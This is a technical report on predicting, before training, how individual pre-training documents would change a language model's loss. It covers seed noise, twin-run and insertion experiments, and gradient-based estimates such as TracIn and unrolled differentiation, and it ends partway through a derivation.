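# Predicting the effect of individual pre-training examples before a language model is trained

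## What is being predicted, and what "before training" rules out

Training data attribution is the study of how a model's behaviour depends on particular examples in its training data. Most of the work starts with a trained model that has done something interesting and looks for the examples responsible. A developer choosing documents for a planned training run may also want to know, before training, how much each document would raise or lower the finished model's performance.

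The obvious users of such a forecast are developers choosing what to train on. They already adjust the mixture of sources, filter parts of the corpus and reorder it, as Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) point out in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*. Auditors want to catch mislabelled or poisoned documents, a use that *Scalable Data Attribution via Forward-Only Test-Time Inference* (2025) lists for attribution in general. Catching them before training matters because removing a document is much easier than removing its effect from a trained model. Matlin and colleagues cite studies in which behaviour that researchers had suppressed in a trained model came back. Owners of text want payment in proportion to what their text contributes, and a licence signed before training has to rest on a prediction of that contribution.

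### What happens in a pre-training run

A language model is a large set of numbers, its weights, together with a fixed procedure that turns a stretch of text into a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Pre-training is the long first stage of training, in which a program adjusts the weights so that the model gives more probability to the tokens that actually come next in a huge corpus. The model's loss on a text is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave each actual token, averaged over the text and measured in nats. Giving the right token a probability of one half results in a loss of 0.69 nats on that token, and a probability of one in twenty results in a loss of 3.0. A change of 0.01 nats in the average loss changes the typical probability of the right token by only about 1 per cent of its value.

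Training proceeds in steps. At each one the program takes a batch of examples and computes the gradient of the loss on them, which states for every weight how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up a little. It then moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction, and the learning rate sets how far. In plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) that is the whole rule:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − ηₜ gₜ

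where θ stands for the weights, η for the learning rate and g for the batch gradient.

Hardly anyone trains a language model that way now. AdamW, the usual optimizer, keeps a running average of past gradients and another of their squares. It updates each weight using its average gradient divided by the square root of its average squared gradient, and also shrinks the weights slightly at every step. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) explains why this matters for attribution. An example's gradient stays in the running averages after its own step, so it keeps affecting the weights. The gradient also changes the divisor, so its effect on the weights is not proportional to the gradient itself.

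*Learned, Then Lost* (Speck and Shepard, 2026) fully specifies a small training run. A GPT-2 model with 124 million weights trains on 2.5 billion tokens of web text in 9,536 steps. Each batch holds 256 rows of 1,024 tokens. The learning rate rises to 0.0006 over the first 200 steps, then falls along a cosine curve to a tenth of that. One row supplies 0.39 per cent of the tokens in its step and about one part in 2.4 million of the whole run, a far larger share than a document has in a commercial run.

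The seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, here the starting weights and the order of the data. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved partway through training, sometimes with the optimizer's running averages.

### The quantity

According to *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), any attribution must specify which model behaviour to explain, which piece of training data to credit, and how to measure the data's influence on that behaviour. The piece of data may be a token, a single example, a group of examples or a whole source. In this report, it is a single example.

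Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, supply a convenient notation. Take a pool of n possible training examples and give each one a weight wᵢ, which multiplies its loss during training. (These example weights have nothing to do with the model's own weights, an unlucky clash that the whole literature shares.) A weight of 0 leaves the example out, and a weight of 1 includes it normally. Write w for the full list. The learning algorithm A turns w into a trained model, and everything else in the plan, such as the architecture, the optimizer and the learning-rate schedule, sits inside A. A measurement φ turns the trained model into one number, for instance its loss on some held-out text. Then

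f(w) = φ(A(w))

is the measured output of the model that results from training with example weights w.

Their example is linear regression, where A picks the line that minimises the weighted squared error and φ is the squared error at one test point. Here f has an exact formula, so a statistician can use it to calculate the effect of removing any data point. Neural networks have no such formula, so in general the only way to evaluate f at a new w is to train the model again.

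The example effect of document i is then a difference between the values of f at two settings of w that differ only in wᵢ. The target run is the full training run whose outcome the developer wants to predict and which has not happened yet. The effect depends on the choice of φ. If φ is a loss, a document helps when including it lowers φ, and the same document may help on one test text and hurt on another.

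### Adding, removing, reweighting

Adding a document and removing it have equal and opposite effects if every other document stays the same. In practice, the two usually start from different corpora, so their effects differ in size. *Simfluence* (Guu, Webson and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical case with two redundant examples, each of which halves the loss on some test item whenever the model trains on it. If the loss starts at 100, adding one of them to a run that contains neither lowers the final loss by 50. Removing one from a run that contains both raises it by only 25, from 25 to 50. Removing both raises it by 75, which is more than the sum of the two separate removals. A document's effect therefore depends on the other documents in the corpus, and a developer who scores candidates one at a time against a fixed corpus will get different scores once other candidates are added.

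"Adding" an example is also ambiguous. It can mean taking an extra training step on the example after the run has ended, a definition that Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023) test alongside ordinary removal in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*. It can also mean replacing another example, because a pre-training run with a fixed number of steps and a fixed batch size has no room for an extra row. Speck and Shepard replaced one row of 256, so a comparison with their unmodified run measures the effect of the new row relative to the one it replaced.

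Reweighting an example is a gentler change than removing it. An example is either in the corpus or out of it, so the outcome has no derivative with respect to its inclusion. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, describe the usual solution, which is to let the example's weight vary continuously from full to zero and take the slope of the outcome at full weight. The slope correctly describes the effect of very small changes in weight. Using it to predict the effect of complete removal assumes that the outcome keeps changing at the same rate until the weight reaches zero, which is an extra claim about f. Matlin and colleagues list removing a document, reweighting it and replacing the whole mixture as distinct counterfactuals, and hold that an estimate for one does not justify conclusions about another. That seems right, and papers ignore the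 distinction often enough that it is worth checking which counterfactual a given score refers to.

There is one more distinction, between a document's presence in the corpus and its use at a particular moment. Classical leave-one-out influence removes the example from the dataset altogether. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, study a narrower change that goes back to earlier work by Hara and colleagues. They delete the example z* from the batch at step s only, keep every later batch as it was, let training finish, and compare:

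effect of the deletion = loss(θ′_T) − loss(θ_T)

where θ_T is the final model of the original run and θ′_T that of the altered one. (Signs vary between papers, and in this paper between the two definitions.)

If a document appears several times, as a repeat or as a copy on another website, deleting one use is different from deleting all of them. Timing matters even for a document used only once, which is common in pre-training because the corpora are so large. Wang and colleagues give the example of an early text on quantum computing. It ends up mattering little if many similar texts follow, because the model learns much the same thing from them, but it keeps its influence if it remains one of the few on its subject. Two identical documents can therefore have different effects at different training steps. A forecast for a single use has to include the step, so the developer must have settled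 the data order in advance.

### One run, or the average run

Training twice on the same data with different seeds produces two different models, so the effect of a document can mean two things. The trajectory-specific effect is the document's effect in one run with a fixed seed and data order. The average effect is the mean of its effects across seeds.

For choosing data, the average effect across seeds is usually the better target, because a developer learns very little about a document from a benefit that appears under only one seed. But the developer will ultimately pay for one run, and somebody who wants to know what a document did to that particular model needs the trajectory-specific effect. Ilyas and Engstrom note that averaging perfect predictions for individual runs over seeds gives a perfect prediction of the average, but a perfect prediction of the average can still be wrong about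 every run. A document can also affect how much runs vary. In a small regression problem, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a training point whose removal shifted the average prediction only modestly but made predictions vary much more between runs.

How much does the seed limit a forecast? Let f̂(w) be the prediction for a corpus w, and let E denote an average over seeds. Ilyas and Engstrom split the expected squared error into two parts:

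E[(f̂(w) − f(w))²] = (f̂(w) − E[f(w)])² + E[(f(w) − E[f(w)])²]

The first term on the right is the reducible error, the gap between the prediction and the average outcome, which a better method shrinks. The remaining term is the irreducible error, the variance of the outcome from seed to seed. It does not contain f̂, so no method that uses only the data can reduce it.

Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, measured how large this second part is for models that they retrained on random subsets of a dataset. They divided the variance due to the seed by the variance due to the choice of subset. The median ratio was 3.43 for a small image classifier on CIFAR-10, 0.19 for BERT on a question-answering dataset (QNLI) and 0.39 for GPT-2 on WikiText-2. By their formula, a perfect predictor of the average outcome would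 have a correlation of 1/√(1 + ratio) with the results of single runs, or 0.48, 0.92 and 0.85 respectively. So on the image task, even a perfect predictor would look mediocre if it were tested against one run per subset.

Those ratios are for whole subsets. Adding or removing a single document changes the average outcome far less than changing the subset does, but the noise from the seed is not correspondingly smaller. Nguyen and colleagues found that this noise often obscured the effect of a single example even in tiny image classifiers. Suppose a document's average effect is a tenth of the standard deviation between seeds. Comparing R runs that include it with R runs that do not, all with separate seeds, gives a standard error of √(2/R) standard deviations, so R must be 800 for the effect to be two standard errors from zero.

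Fixing the seed removes the irreducible term. Every random choice is now part of A, f(w) has one value for each w, and the trajectory-specific effect is a definite but still unknown number. Speck and Shepard measured it with twin runs, identical except for the one row under test. They confirmed that the weights agreed bit for bit after step 199, then changed a row at step 200 and trained both copies to the end. Measuring one effect this way takes two full runs. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) calculate in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* that covering a whole training set of n examples takes n + 1 trained models, which would be about 2.4 million for the rows of that small GPT-2 run.

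Even a determinate function can be hard to predict. Ilyas and Engstrom warn that many standard training routines are not smooth in the example weights, so doubling a tiny change to the weights may not even roughly double its effect. No simple predictor works for such a routine, even when the seed is fixed.

A true twin run needs identical hardware behaviour as well as the same seed. Deng and colleagues count floating-point precision and the non-deterministic behaviour of graphics processors as errors that affect even direct retraining, though they found them small beside the errors of the attribution methods they studied. The effect is not always negligible. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), a model and its repeat under the same seed ended 6.40 apart in weight space, while models with different post-training seeds ended 34.3 apart.

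### What a method may look at

If retraining is out of the question, a prediction has to come from some other evidence, and the kinds of evidence form a ladder.

| Information | What it offers | In hand before the target run starts? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text of the candidates | Content, style, source, duplicates | Yes |
| Starting weights | Each example's gradient at step 0 | Yes, once the developer has chosen the seed |
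| Other models' runs | Gradients, checkpoints and outcomes from smaller or earlier models | Yes, for the price of those runs |
| Early checkpoints of the target run | Gradients from the real model, part-trained | No |
| The completed target run | Every step, and the final weights | No |

Researchers have drawn up similar lists, mostly to address a different difficulty. Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, distinguish people who can rerun the training algorithm, people who have its checkpoints and people who have only the final model. They argue that each group attributes to a different object: the algorithm, the path of training, or the finished model. Before training, the path and the model do not exist, so only the algorithm is left, and the developer cannot afford to run it repeatedly. Zhang, Deng and colleagues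 (2025), in *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, consider a situation closer to the developer's. Most of their scenarios concern outsiders whom a company has denied access to its model, but one, "Attribution Without Training", covers a person who knows the full configuration and has no trained model. They name early data curation as a use for it.

Predicting the effect of examples from early checkpoints is useful, but it is a different task from predicting it before training. Early checkpoints come from the right model, and the first few per cent of a run cost only a few per cent of the money. But by then the developer has committed to a corpus, or at least to its opening stretch, and can only change what comes later.

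Most attribution methods stand on the top rung. According to *Traceprop* (2026), the dominant ones "all share the same shape: they run after training", with a pass over the entire training set at a finished checkpoint. Part of the reason is demand, since debugging or a copyright dispute begins with something a finished model has produced. The mathematics pulls the same way. The standard first-order formula for the effect of a single use multiplies three things: the example's gradient at the step where the run used it, a curvature term for every step after that, and the gradient of the measured output at the final weights. All of these belong to the run. (An example in the very first batch is a partial exception, because its own gradient depends only on the starting weights.)

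The term "predictive" data attribution can mislead, because the method Ilyas and Engstrom describe with it requires a training run. It predicts how a model would have turned out on different data. It does this by computing a metagradient, the derivative of the finished model's output with respect to a choice made before training, in this case the example weights. This requires carrying out the training run and then working backwards through it, which takes three to five times as much compute as training for each test item. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) classifies trajectory-specific methods as "replay", which describes them better.

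To make a forecast, such a method needs a substitute for the run that hasn't happened yet. The substitute can be the starting weights alone or a reference run, meaning any past run that can supply gradients or outcomes. A reference run may come from a proxy model, which is a smaller or more briefly trained stand-in for the target. A collection of past runs can also serve as the reference. Guu and colleagues fit a simulator to earlier runs, then feed it the planned order of examples for a future one. They add that pre-training is a difficult case, because a single run can take months and few developers have many past runs to use.

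Using any substitute for the target run means assuming, without a derivation, that an example has a similar effect in both. This may hold for some documents and fail for others, and Matlin and colleagues give a reason to expect failures. The value of data depends on the state of the model, the rest of the mixture and how much training remains, so a document's past contribution and its future value are separate quantities. Data that helped to form an ability may add little once the model has it, and data that did nothing in one run may become useful in another where the model has learned the prerequisites. Such a document would accurately score near zero on a small model that never learns those prerequisites, even though it could be useful in the target run.

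## Measuring the effect of one example directly

It is hard to judge a forecast without knowing roughly how large the predicted effect is. A twin run measures that effect directly. Speck and Shepard's 2026 twin run, which used the small GPT-2 model described above, seems to be the cleanest measurement so far of one pre-training example's effect.

### One row at step 200

The experiment used 32 models, one for each combination of four versions of the training data and eight random seeds. One version was the original data. Each of the other three replaced one of the 256 rows at step 200 with a row containing a 194-token passage. The passage was a biography of Jimmie Nicol (a real stand-in drummer for the Beatles) in one version, a biography of Gizmo Harrington (a fictional Beatles pianist) in another, and random keyboard characters in the third. The learning rate peaked at step 200, when a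 single update could change the weights the most.

The new row also contained text around the passage, which was the same in all three altered versions. Comparing an altered run with the matching unaltered run would therefore combine the effects of adding the passage, adding the surrounding text and removing the original row. To isolate the passage's effect, Speck and Shepard compared the two biography runs with each other and measured how much better each one predicted the biography in its training data.

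| Biography | Gain after 50 steps (nats) | Gain at the final step (nats) | Minimum detectable effect at the final step (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harrington (invented) | 0.039 | 0.0095 (p = 0.25) | 0.025 |
| Nicol (real) | 0.044 | −0.0093 (p = 0.71) | 0.079 |

After 50 steps, all eight seeds showed a gain for both passages, so the model had measurably learned each passage from one exposure in one row of one batch. By the end of training, neither gain was distinguishable from zero.

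The paper's title says "learned, then lost", but the evidence for "lost" is stronger for the Harrington passage than for the Nicol passage. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true effect that the experiment had an 80 per cent chance of detecting. Harrington's early gain was well above that threshold, so it almost certainly did not survive intact. Nicol's was only about half of its threshold, so it could have survived in full without being detected. The reported thresholds imply 95 per cent intervals for the final gain of roughly −0.009 to 0.028 nats for Harrington and −0.067 to 0.048 nats for Nicol. Each interval includes both zero and half of that passage's early gain.

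The choice of comparison mattered a good deal. When Speck and Shepard instead compared altered runs with their unaltered twins, the largest final difference was 0.052 nats. It appeared in all eight seeds, even though the altered run was scored on a biography that was not in its training data. They attributed this to drift that all the altered runs shared, but in a less careful twin experiment it could easily have been mistaken for learning.

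### Why distance between weights misleads

Comparing the same pairs of runs by their final weights gives a very different result. The straight-line distance between an altered run and its twin averaged 235, against 533 for two unaltered runs with different seeds. One row of text therefore produced 44.1 per cent as much separation as changing the initial weights and the whole data order.

The interpolation loss barrier measures separation in terms of what the models do. Take the final weights θ_A and θ_B of two runs, mix them in proportions running from all A to all B, and measure the held-out loss L of each mixture. The barrier is the largest amount by which the mixture's loss exceeds the straight line between the two endpoint losses:

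barrier = max over α of { L((1 − α)θ_A + αθ_B) − [(1 − α)L(θ_A) + αL(θ_B)] }

A low barrier means that the two models lie in one connected region of good weights, and a high barrier means that a ridge of bad ones separates them. Speck and Shepard used 21 evenly spaced values of α. The barrier between an altered run and its twin averaged 0.148 nats, and between different seeds it averaged 4.93, so the ratio was 3.0 per cent. (That ratio is not exact in any deep sense. Mixtures of two different seeds reach a loss of about 8.1 nats, which is already most of the way to random guessing, so the larger barrier has little room to grow.)

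Of the two measures, distance is the misleading one. Random characters moved the weights as far as the biographies did, to within 2 per cent, so the distance doesn't show what the row contained. It also grew while the effect on the passage faded, because small differences between runs tend to grow as training continues. For the Harrington runs, the distance was 1.4 at the checkpoint where the gain was clear and 237 at the end.

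A network's internal units can swap places without changing any prediction. Two seeds will generally arrange these units differently, which also adds to the measured distance between them. Twins largely avoid this problem because they start from the same weights, which is why Speck and Shepard call 44.1 per cent a lower bound.

The barrier did not distinguish the two biographies either. Their barriers differed by 0.007 nats, against a minimum detectable effect of 0.032.

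These results all come from one pair of biographies, one insertion step, one model size and one corpus. Only the real subject had a true biography and a name that appeared in the training data, so even a clear difference between the passages would have had several possible explanations. More seeds would not separate those explanations. Speck and Shepard would use their next runs, at 9.8 hours each, to test more pairs of passages.

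### How many runs it takes to check one forecast

A developer usually cares less about the document's own text than about general performance. The usual proxy for that is loss on unrelated held-out text. On this measure, the two biography versions differed by 0.00044 nats (p = 0.31), and the experiment's minimum detectable effect was 0.0013 nats.

Suppose that a method predicts a difference of 0.0001 nats between two versions of a run, and somebody wants to check it. The standard deviation of the paired difference across seeds was 0.001143 nats. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the number of seeds is approximately

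n ≈ [(1.96 + 0.84) × 0.001143 / 0.0001]² ≈ 1,025

Each seed needs a run of both versions, so measuring the effect on a 124-million-parameter model takes about 2,050 runs and 20,000 hours, or 2.3 years on one machine. The number of seeds needed grows with the inverse square of the effect, a general rule that *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* gives for leave-one-out measurements. An effect of 0.00001 nats would take about 100,000 seeds.

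An effect of 0.0001 nats is probably too large to expect from an ordinary row. The model's loss starts near 10.8 nats, the loss from guessing uniformly among GPT-2's 50,257 tokens, and ends near 3.2. Dividing that drop equally among the 2.4 million rows gives each one about 0.000003 nats. Removing an ordinary row should raise the loss by less than this equal share, because other rows teach much of the same material. Detecting even the equal share would take about a million seeds. Some rows surely matter far more than the average, but a method that ranks ordinary documents has to predict differences of about this size correctly.

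The figure of 1,025 is rough because the standard deviation comes from only eight seeds, and the true requirement could plausibly be anywhere between 450 and 4,200. The standard deviation also describes the difference between two inserted passages, whereas a developer would compare runs with and without a document. More held-out text might reduce some of the spread.

These numbers are for the average effect. Two runs are enough to measure the trajectory-specific effect, but in this experiment it typically varied by about 0.001 nats between seeds, and its average was too small to detect. If the average were 0.0001 nats, a perfect prediction of it would typically differ from the result of a single twin comparison by ten times the predicted effect. Most of the difference in held-out loss between one pair of runs would then be specific to that trajectory, and it isn't obvious that anything known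 before training could predict it.

It is therefore impractical to validate forecasts of general performance one document at a time on a realistic run. One alternative is to shrink the corpus until each example has a measurable effect. *LoRIF* (2026), which introduces a method for scoring examples from a model's gradients, trained GPT-2 on 1,024 sequences. It compared training on the full set with training on 50 versions that each left out one sequence, using the same 50 seeds for every version, for 2,550 runs in all. Together, these runs processed about 4 billion tokens, fewer than two of Speck and Shepard's runs did. Averaged over seeds, the measured effects had a mean rank correlation of 0.40 with the method's scores. However, each sequence was about a thousandth of the corpus, and the scores came from models that had already finished training.

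An older shortcut is to train the finished model a little longer without the example, instead of retraining it from scratch. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) cautions that this may measure the effect of the extra training steps instead of the effect of the missing example, especially if the model had not converged.

### Inserting many texts into one run

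Measuring how training on an example changes the model's predictions of that same text takes much less compute, because researchers can insert thousands of texts into a single training run and measure the effect of each one separately.

Later experiments followed the design of *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024). Chang, Park and colleagues resumed training OLMo, an open language model, from saved checkpoints and inserted passages about invented people and events. Some passages appeared once, some ten times at intervals of 100 steps, and some in ten different paraphrases. The probability the model assigned to the inserted facts jumped soon after each exposure and then fell. It took a few steps to peak because the optimizer uses running averages of the gradients.

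The fraction of the gain that remained fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of steps, so about as much was lost between 10 and 100 steps as between 100 and 1,000. Verbatim repeats produced a larger immediate gain than paraphrases, but the model forgot them faster, and the two ended at a similar level. Chang and colleagues proposed that gains on a fact build up only if the fact recurs before the previous gain has worn off.

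The closest successor, *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026), reran a real 50-billion-token training stage of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, changing only selected stretches of the data. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the model's data order, so the researchers could reproduce the stage and use the institute's released model as the control. They matched documents in 7,814 pairs by source, length and difficulty, and tossed a coin to decide which document in each pair to insert.

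For the 4,832 pairs of new documents that the run used once, the inserted document gained on average 0.0221 nats per token more than its partner by the end, with a standard error of 0.0004. A single exposure can therefore leave a trace on average. The effect for any particular document is much less certain, because the differences had a standard deviation of 0.031, larger than their mean, and one altered run is not enough to tell how much of that spread would recur under another seed. After the standard later stages of training for a chat model, 89 per cent of the average effect remained, but the effects for individual pairs had a correlation of only 0.32 with their earlier values.

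Banaei and colleagues also scored saved checkpoints and found heavy forgetting that scoring only the finished model would miss. Documents placed in the first 4,000 of 23,852 updates had a gain of 0.084 nats at its measured peak, of which at most 21 per cent remained at the end. Documents placed after update 20,000 had a peak gain of only 0.022 nats, but up to 82 per cent of it remained. Both groups therefore finished with a gain of about 0.018 nats. The learning rate in this stage falls steadily to zero, so the model learns less from a late document, but there is less training afterwards to overwrite the gain.

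I would not conclude from Speck and Shepard's null result that a single early exposure has no lasting effect. Detecting a real remaining effect of about 0.008 nats would have required roughly 55 seeds, and they had eight. Their final estimate for the Harrington passage was 24 per cent of its early gain, close to the 21 per cent that early documents kept in the OLMo run, though the match may be a coincidence, since the Nicol estimate was negative.

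The learning rate also seems to predict forgetting better than the number of steps does. *Octen-WebGR* (2026) trained a model that retrieves web pages by generating their identifiers. Examples followed by 5,900 further steps at a very low learning rate were retained just as well as examples seen later. Retention depended on the learning rate at the exposure and the sum of the learning rates after it. Both come from the schedule, so a developer knows them before training starts.

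Studies using other schedules and measures have found different effects of timing. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained models of 1 and 8 billion parameters with texts inserted between 0 and 256 times. By the end of training, the smaller models showed no memorisation of texts inserted only in the first quarter, but they memorised texts inserted only in the last quarter more than the same texts spread evenly. Memorisation also grew more slowly with repetition when the corpus was 500 billion tokens instead of 100 billion. A document repeated the same number of times therefore has a smaller effect in a larger run, so measurements from a small run may overstate its effect in a large one.

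In the OLMo 2 experiment, the average gain for scientific papers from arXiv grew nearly in proportion to the number of exposures. It was 0.023 nats after one exposure, 0.080 after four, 0.328 after sixteen and 0.726 after thirty-two. These gains were measured on the papers' own text, in one training stage.

### Own text and general performance

None of these gains shows that a document made the model better at anything else. In the Hubble models, inserting test questions just once raised accuracy on those questions for three benchmarks. Accuracy on other questions from the same benchmarks mostly did not improve, and on one benchmark, WinoGrande, it fell. Even a method that perfectly predicted the gain on inserted questions could therefore be useless for choosing training data.

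*Train Once, Answer All* (Bordt and Pawelczyk, 2025) ran ten experiments inside one 210-billion-token training run, changing 1.8 per cent of the tokens. Accuracy on 10,000 unrelated benchmark questions barely changed, at 55.15 per cent against 55.51 for the unmodified model. If the two scores were independent, the standard error of their difference would be about 0.7 points, so the result is not evidence of harm, though it doesn't rule out a small effect. In the same run, replacing 0.09 per cent of the data with synthetic arithmetic problems clearly improved accuracy on new problems of that kind, which shows that a group of examples can improve a skill.

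Several experiments can be combined in one training run when each has its own outcome to measure. Bordt and Pawelczyk tested whether such experiments interfere by briefly training a checkpoint on the data for one experiment at a time and measuring the outcomes of the others. They found no significant interference. But when the outcome is general performance, a thousand inserted documents all affect the same held-out loss, so a single run shows only their combined effect.

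The OLMo 2 experiment did detect a combined effect of this kind. Banaei and colleagues inserted 60.8 million tokens of arXiv papers into the altered run, and the loss on other arXiv papers, which neither model had trained on, was 0.042 nats per token lower in that run. This was almost twice the extra reduction for the inserted papers themselves. The shift was far larger than the average difference between two seeds, though the researchers could not fully separate it from differences in hardware behaviour. If every inserted token had contributed equally, a 10,000-token paper would have lowered the loss on other arXiv papers by about 0.000007 nats per token.

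## Deriving a first-order estimate

Most methods avoid retraining by using gradients to estimate the effects of examples. These estimates are first-order, meaning they treat the outcome as a linear function of small changes in the examples' weights. The easiest way to derive one is to start with a single step of plain SGD and then account for the rest of the run.

### One training step

Let L be the loss on the held-out text that the developer cares about, and ∇L its gradient. A training step moves the weights by −ηₜgₜ. For a short move, the loss changes by about the gradient times the move:

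L(θₜ₊₁) − L(θₜ) ≈ −ηₜ ∇L(θₜ) · gₜ

The dot product multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. It is positive when the gradients from the batch and the held-out text point in broadly the same direction, in which case the step lowers the held-out loss. Researchers call this gradient alignment.

The batch gradient is a sum with one term per example. If g is one example's term, that example contributes about ηₜ∇L(θₜ) · g to the fall in loss. When the optimizer averages over the batch, g is the example's gradient divided by the batch size.

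This ignores the fact that ∇L itself changes as the weights move. The Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives, records how fast each part of a gradient changes as each weight changes. Writing C for the Hessian of the held-out loss, the next term in the approximation is ½ηₜ²gₜᵀCgₜ. With that term included, leaving the example out of the batch would raise the loss after the step by about

ηₜ ∇L(θₜ) · g − ηₜ² gᵀC(gₜ − ½g)

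The correction contains the whole batch gradient gₜ, so the example's effect now depends on the other examples in the batch. If their gradients point in the same direction and the loss curves upwards in that direction, each example has a smaller effect.

Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, note that there is no obvious way to divide the exact change in loss among the examples in a batch. Dropping the second-order term solves this, because the linear estimate that remains is a sum with one term per example. For a network with 240,000 weights that reads handwritten digits, they compared this estimate with the true change in loss at individual steps and found a correlation of 0.978. The digit experiments used low learning rates and large batches, which make a linear estimate more accurate.

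### Adding up the steps

TracIn, the method that Garima and colleagues propose, sums the one-step estimates over every step t that used the example:

TracIn score = Σ ηₜ ∇L(θₜ) · g(θₜ)

Computing this exactly requires revisiting every step that used the example. A practical approximation computes the product at a handful of saved checkpoints, as though the run had used the example at each one. Developers can also use this method to score new candidate documents that the run never used, as long as they remember that the checkpoints were trained without them.

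Most pre-training documents appear only once, so for them the checkpoint version is closer to a total over several moments when the run might have used the document than to a sum over actual uses. That could be an advantage if the developer has not yet decided the data order.

On the digit task, scores from one checkpoint in the middle of the run matched the step-by-step scores better than scores from the last checkpoint did, because gradients are small once the loss has flattened. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, warns that using only selected checkpoints can make the scores less accurate.

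A common variant replaces the dot product with the cosine of the angle between the gradients. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (2026) describes LESS, a method for choosing instruction-tuning data that does this. Using the cosine stops an example's length from dominating its score through the size of its gradient. But a cosine has no units of loss, so it can rank documents without estimating how many nats each would change the loss by.

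The strongest evidence for TracIn comes from finding wrong labels. *Garima and colleagues* changed the labels of 10 per cent of the images in CIFAR-10, a standard image dataset, and ranked every image by its estimated effect on its own loss. The top fifth of the ranking contained more than 80 per cent of the wrong labels, compared with less than half for the two rival methods. A method can find wrong labels this way even if it misjudges the size of an example's effect on anything else.

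TracIn also differs from the effect of removal because it divides the fall in loss that occurred among the training examples. With batches of one example, the exact version of the scores adds up to the total fall in loss over the run. For example, suppose the loss starts at 100 and training uses the two redundant examples from *Simfluence*, each of which halves the loss. The example that comes first gets a score of 50 and the other gets 25, but removing either one raises the final loss by 25.

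Garima and colleagues regard this as a strength, since deleting one of two copies may change nothing even when deleting both would. That is a fair point for explaining a finished model, but a developer deciding whether to pay for the second copy needs to know the effect of leaving it out.

### Following a change to the end of the run

TracIn leaves out everything that happens after the example's own step. Removing an example changes the weights slightly, so every later batch produces a slightly different gradient. Unrolling follows that change through each later update.

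Suppose that the run used the example at step t*. Give it a weight of 1 − ε at that step, so that ε = 0 is the original run and ε = 1 removes the example. Let δₜ be the rate at which the weights θₜ change as ε rises from zero. Immediately after step t*,

δ = η_{t*} g

because the original update included a move of −η_{t*}g, and reducing the example's weight takes some of that move away. At each later step, the training program computes the batch gradient at slightly different weights. If Hₜ is the Hessian of the training loss on that batch, the gradient changes by Hₜδₜ, and the update subtracts ηₜ times this change:

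δₜ₊₁ = δₜ − ηₜHₜδₜ = (I − ηₜHₜ)δₜ

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector as it is. Repeating this until the last step, and then using the held-out gradient to turn a change in weights into a change in loss, gives the unrolled estimate:

L(θ′_T) − L(θ_T) ≈ η_{t*} ∇L(θ_T)ᵀ [(I − η_{T−1}H_{T−1}) ⋯ (I − η_{t*+1}H_{t*+1})] g

A positive value means that removing the example raises the held-out loss, so the example was helping. Reading the formula from right to left, the example's gradient g, scaled by its learning rate, is the initial displacement of the weights. Each bracket carries the displacement through one more step of training. The latest step is on the left, and the order matters because matrices generally do not commute. Multiplying by the final gradient ∇L(θ_T) converts the final displacement into a first-order change in the held-out loss.

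Suppose the model has only one weight, so every factor is an ordinary number. The learning rate is 0.1 throughout, the example's gradient is 2, the final held-out gradient is 0.5, and two more training steps follow the one that uses the example.

| Curvature at both later steps | Factor for each step | Estimated rise in loss from removal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 0.1 × 0.5 × 1² × 2 = 0.100 |
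| 3 | 0.7 | 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.7² × 2 = 0.049 |
| −3 | 1.3 | 0.1 × 0.5 × 1.3² × 2 = 0.169 |
| 25 | −1.5 | 0.1 × 0.5 × (−1.5)² × 2 = 0.225 |

With no curvature, the gradient on the later batches is the same wherever the weights are, so the displacement does not change. With a curvature of 3, the loss on the later batches has a minimum, and training moves both versions of the model towards it, so the effect fades. With a curvature of −3, the loss has a maximum instead, and each step moves the two versions further apart. After ten later steps instead of two, the estimates would be 0.003 for a curvature of 3 and 1.4 for −3.

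In one dimension, the effect fades only if the learning rate times the curvature lies between 0 and 2, so positive curvature is not enough. At a curvature of 25, each step overshoots the minimum, and the displacement changes sign and grows.

A real model's curvature differs by direction, so later training can erase part of an example's effect and preserve another part. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* explains that training erases displacements in directions of high curvature and preserves them in flat ones. When the steps are small, the product of factors in a direction with steady curvature h is close to exp(−h × the sum of the later learning rates). This fits the link between retention and later learning rates in *Octen-WebGR*.

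Deng and colleagues treat the number of later steps, K, as a setting, which allows estimates anywhere between a one-step score and a full unrolling. With K = 0, the estimate measures only whether an example helps immediately, and with the largest possible K, it tracks the example's effect to the end of the run. A larger K captures more of how the effect later fades or grows, but it also accumulates more approximation error.

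### Working backwards for every example at once

Carrying displacements forward takes a separate calculation for each training example. It is much cheaper to start at the end. Let a be a vector that begins as ∇L(θ_T), and move it back through the run:

a_T = ∇L(θ_T), then aₜ = (I − ηₜHₜ)aₜ₊₁

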